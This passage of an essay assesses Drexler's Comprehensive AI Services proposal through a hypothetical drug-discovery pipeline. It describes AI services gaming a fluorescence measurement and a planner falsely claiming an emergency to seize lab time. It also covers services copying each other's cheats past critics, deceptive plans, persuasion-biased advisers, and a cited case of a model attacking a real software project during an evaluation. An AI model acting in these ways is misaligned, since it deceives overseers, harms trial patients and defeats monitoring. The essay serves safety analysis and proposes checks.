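If all four hold, a strongly optimized service should have little capacity for anything except its task, just as a car tuned for racing can't carry a busload of people. Drexler expects an efficient translation system to be unable to plan a vehicle's route, and any service to lack the spare capacity for elaborate schemes.

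This is a good argument against expecting useless abilities, but a cross-domain strategy is useful for the task. Suppose a service loses 5 points for the computing it uses to look for outside help, and gains 20 points when it succeeds. Looking raises its average score if it succeeds more than one time in four. Stronger optimization then makes the habit more reliable, and removes it only if the success rate is lower. A tight budget doesn't rule out such strategies either, since some of Layzell's evolved circuits became radios with only ten transistors.

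Drexler relies on the penalty for unwanted effects to protect against harmful shortcuts. He suggests training a model on news, history, law and fiction to predict what people would disapprove of, and using it to assess plans. He acknowledges that such a model could miss consequences nobody predicted, though it should work better on effects that a plan intends. It would probably flag a plan to frighten a depot manager, but it couldn't flag a habit that never appears as a plan, such as marking every route as urgent because this has tended to work well.

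### A drug designed by separate services

A standard example of the danger from a single powerful agent is that, if asked to cure cancer, it might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that nobody would have a reason to hand all of biomedical research to one system. The work includes modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients, and the law already requires people to oversee much of it.

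He doesn't follow a particular drug through the process, but it might go like this. A company wants a molecule that blocks a protein some tumour needs in order to grow, and it divides the work among six services:

- A reading service searches published papers and proposes a protein to target.
- A design service generates candidate molecules.
- A prediction service estimates how well each molecule binds to the protein and how toxic it is.
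- A laboratory service makes the most promising candidates and measures their binding.
- A trial service chooses clinics and writes letters inviting patients to take part.
- A planning service decides which of the others to call, in what order and with what budget.

People choose the target and approve the trial.

A cross-domain strategy could start in the design service. Suppose the laboratory measures binding by how brightly a sample glows, and the company trains the design service on the results. A molecule that glows on its own would score well without binding to the protein. Training could favour such molecules even if the service has no representation of light or laboratories.

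The planning service has broader knowledge and can call other services. Suppose the company scores it on getting a drug into trials by December, and the laboratory is fully booked until January. The planner needs knowledge of laboratories, budgets and staff to do its job. It could describe the project as a medical emergency to take another team's laboratory time, or order recruitment letters that play down the risks. It doesn't need to be able to write a persuasive letter, because another service can write one.

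A strategy could also arise from the pipeline as a whole. For example, the trial service might learn to choose clinics that finish quickly, which happen to be those that ask patients the fewest questions, and to write letters that appeal mostly to healthy, uncomplaining people. The resulting trials would reveal few side effects, although no service was optimising for that result. If the company compares several versions of the pipeline and keeps the one that gets the most drugs approved, it selects for such trials. Similarly, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training favoured recommenders that changed their users.

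| Where the strategy enters | Main route | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Design service | Selection | A second measurement of binding that doesn't use light |
| Planning service | Planning | A person who approves every request to someone outside the project |
| Whole pipeline | Selection among versions | Long-term follow-up of patients by an independent group |

Dividing the work lets engineers test the design service alone, which makes the first check easier. It doesn't help with the last check, because each service would pass its own test.

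### The service that plans the others

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) sums up his doubts as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Both problems arise with the planner, a service able to combine the others for any new task. Ngo argues that it would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could pursue them through the services it controls. He guesses that Drexler would split the planner into bounded services as well, in which case they disagree about how well a divided planner would perform.

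Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, made this point in a comment on Shah's summary. Suppose someone asks a bounded planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service may finish on time and within its budget but still return a plan that involves deceiving anyone who would interfere. Shah replied that the troubling subgoals would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made them easier to notice and fix, though he couldn't really say why.

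One reason may be that people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. But Dai imagined a developer who removes the parts of the planner that explain things to people and sends its plans straight to other programs. This would save time and money but eliminate most of the advantage Shah had in mind.

A plan that people do read may also be written to persuade them. To remove the incentive to persuade, Drexler proposes rewarding an adviser only for *v*, the value of the result if the client follows the advice. A developer who scores the adviser by what actually happens rewards *q* × *v*, where *q* is the probability that the client accepts the advice. Suppose a candid trial plan is worth 10 to the company and has a 50 percent chance of approval, while a slicker plan is worth 6 and has a 90 percent chance. Rewarding *q* × *v* favours the slicker plan by 5.4 to 5, while rewarding *v* alone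 favours the candid plan by 10 to 6.

The proposal is sound in principle, but *v* is hard to measure. The company sees results only for plans that somebody accepted, and people can accept a plan because it makes a bad result look good. Drexler adds that competition may undo the benefit anyway, because developers who depend on demand for advice will profit from making it appealing.

Drexler and Ngo also disagree about how long people would stay in charge. Drexler expects machines to take over fast decisions, as in trading or missile defence, but not strategy. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options, and that choosing among them takes little time. Ngo answers that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI system's advice has no reason to be there. He argues that companies would then drift towards systems that both decide and act,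 perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Here the evidence favours Ngo. Developers already give agents command lines, email accounts and long tasks, and requiring a person to approve every step would remove much of their value to buyers.

### Would one system do the work better?

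A safe set of services won't help much if a single system outperforms it. Ngo points out that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. He accepts that an advanced system might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people be able to understand the parts' roles and connections, because training usually finds better arrangements than people design. Shah makes a similar point from the record of deep learning. He expected services to come first, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

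Drexler replies that training a system from start to finish works well within a task, but that it's unclear what this would mean for every task at once. He asks what single objective would teach a system both to drive and to hold a witty conversation, given how poorly skills transferred even between similar video games. He adds that a system trained only on roads would rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. He would solve this with a shared component containing knowledge about people.

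The playground example supports broad training at least as well as it supports components. Language models learn about children, roads and conversation from the same text, with the single objective of predicting what comes next. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, and that one general technology was now providing many of them. He wrote that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build, though it didn't settle the matter. General agents also seemed closer to him than they had before.

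Opinions differ on how well Drexler's forecast has aged. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* thinks the trend has been towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was already more unified than one would expect from Drexler's writing. Both have a point, because there are many AI products, mostly with limited jobs, but they run on a few general models.

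### When the services share a general model

Drexler's 2019 report relies on two limits. The first is on information, because a service can't use facts that were absent from its training and inputs, and nobody could work out an encyclopedia article from physics alone. The second is on the task. A translation service may contain a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate. A company that builds its services on a general model gives up most of the first limit and has to rely on the second.

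Translation is an unusually favourable example, though. A translation system is scored on the words it returns, and borrowing a server or writing to a council wouldn't improve them. It also finishes in one step, without seeing what effect its output has. The prediction service in the drug pipeline is similar, since it returns two numbers per molecule.

The planner is more like the agent in UK AISI's hacking exercise. That task was also bounded, but Mythos 5 attacked a real software project because success there might have helped before the run ended. Shah's summary allows for this exception, since it says a bounded service has no use for the standard instrumental subgoals unless they help with the task before it reaches the bound. A deadline therefore protects against schemes that take longer than the deadline, but gives little protection against quicker ones.

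Scott Alexander offered a different kind of reassurance in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019). He imagined a system that learns how to get paperclips by studying gigabytes of records about how people have got them. It would understand better than anyone why some methods had worked, but wouldn't go far beyond them to completely new strategies. It would give its plans to a person, who might then make paperclips 10 percent more effectively.

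Even if this is right about novelty, it may be little comfort, because a service can use a strategy from outside its job without inventing it. A general model used to plan drug trials, for example, has surely read about people who falsified them. Alexander's picture fits a system whose records all concern paperclips, but not a model that has also read about many other subjects and can recall what people have done in them.

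Alexander also wondered whether thinking can remain separate from agency. People decide which books to read and which part of a problem to look at first, and a system that did the same might outperform one that didn't. By 2026, AI systems largely do make such choices. The reading service in the pipeline would probably be an agent that chooses its own searches, and someone would have to limit which sites it can write to as well as which it can read.

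Drexler did not find language models very reassuring, because they can imitate many kinds of people and could readily act out the worst kind of agent if something prompted them to. Research on emergent misalignment has since shown that a developer can cause this by accident, by fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow domain. So even if a service has a narrow job, a company can't infer that the model behind it has only narrow tendencies.

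He also concluded, more hopefully, that a general model is easy to turn into a specialist. Developers can fine-tune it, give it a prompt for one task and erase its memory afterwards. This is true, and it makes a modest form of CAIS easier to build than it was in 2019. The safety of such a system now depends almost entirely on what each service can access or affect. If the prediction service can return only two numbers, its ability to write a letter matters much less.

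### Can services check one another?

Drexler proposes that services criticize each other's work. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude against the people using them. He thinks collusion is fragile and lists conditions that disrupt it: many participants, different histories and aims, tasks that happen once, little knowledge of what the others are doing, and a scheme that fails if even one participant defects. A sensible design has most of these features anyway, because a company that wants good answers would want several services proposing solutions and several different critics looking for flaws.

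The benefit of using several critics depends on how different they are. If five critics each miss a dangerous plan 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the probability may be close to 1 in 5. Giving the copies different prompts and fine-tuning should lower that probability, but probably not to 1 in 3,000, because they learned nearly everything they know in the same pretraining.

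Services can also end up cheating together without agreeing to. Suppose the drug company runs many design services in parallel and lets each one see the others' submissions. One submits a molecule that glows by itself, and the laboratory accepts it. The others might rarely have found this trick alone, but now they can copy it. IBM Research saw a related effect in which a model cheated more after being trained on a cheating model's outputs.

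Imitation of this kind would be a serious problem for a proposal that depends on services monitoring each other. Drexler's conditions make it hard to sustain a joint deception, but agents can copy each other without a joint plan, each for its own reasons, and the copying doesn't fail when one of them defects. Adding agents may even make the problem worse, because any one of them could be the first to cheat.

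A rough calculation suggests that the spread of cheating could depend on how many other agents see each agent's work. If each cheating agent shows its work to *k* others, and each copies the cheating with probability *c*, one cheat leads on average to *k* × *c* more. If *c* were 0.4, cheating would tend to die out when agents show their work to two others (0.8) and to spread when they show it to three (1.2). If *c* were 0.9, it would tend to spread even with two (1.8). These values are assumptions, and a company would have to measure *c* for its own agents.

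A critic that rejects a cheat in front of the other services could help to spread it, because an agent that sees a teammate's trick fail still learns that the trick exists and might try a version the critic would miss. The drug company would do better to have its critics report privately to an engineer, and to start the design service afresh for each batch of molecules, with no record of other services' cheating. Drexler recommended much of this in 2019, when he proposed services that have no memory of earlier problems and receive only the information their task needs. Current teams of agents often share notes and a common history instead, because that helps them coordinate.

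### Abilities that exist only in the group

A group of services can also do things that none of its members can do alone. Suppose one service can only write letters and another can only send them. Neither could persuade a council to reopen a road, and testing each one separately would reveal nothing worrying. Connecting them creates that ability without further training.

Some group abilities develop during training. Drexler describes a translation system in which one part of the network sends each piece of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "experts". The experts all had the same design and nobody assigned them subjects, but they came to specialize in different features of grammar and meaning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso studied a less desirable case, in which two pricing programs could keep prices high, an ability that belonged mostly to the pair rather than to either program.

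Drexler's later writing relies on groups of models being powerful. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, he expects coordinated small models to outcompete large ones on narrow tasks, which could make superintelligence both nearer and safer. A reader commenting on the guide complains that Drexler says too little about how structured workflows would replace agents. The complaint seems fair, because the arrangement's safety depends on that structure. If coordination gives a group of small models the abilities of a large one, the company can no longer infer what the group can do from the limits on each model.

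Drexler warned in 2019 that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he called for more study of when this happens. He compared a whole system's tendency to gain resources and improve itself with similar tendencies in an economy, which has no will of its own. The comparison is apt, but the lack of a will doesn't limit the effects, since an economy can use up a fishery without anyone planning it.

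The drug company should therefore test the assembled pipeline as well as its parts. It could give the pipeline a deadline, a fully booked simulated laboratory and invented colleagues whose laboratory time the pipeline could take, and record every request the pipeline sends outside the project. Then it could replace one service at a time with a version built on a different model. If false claims of urgency stopped only when the company replaced the planner, the planner would be the source of the problem. If replacing any one of the services stopped them, the strategy would depend on the combination, and the company would have to repeat the test each time it upgraded any of the six services.
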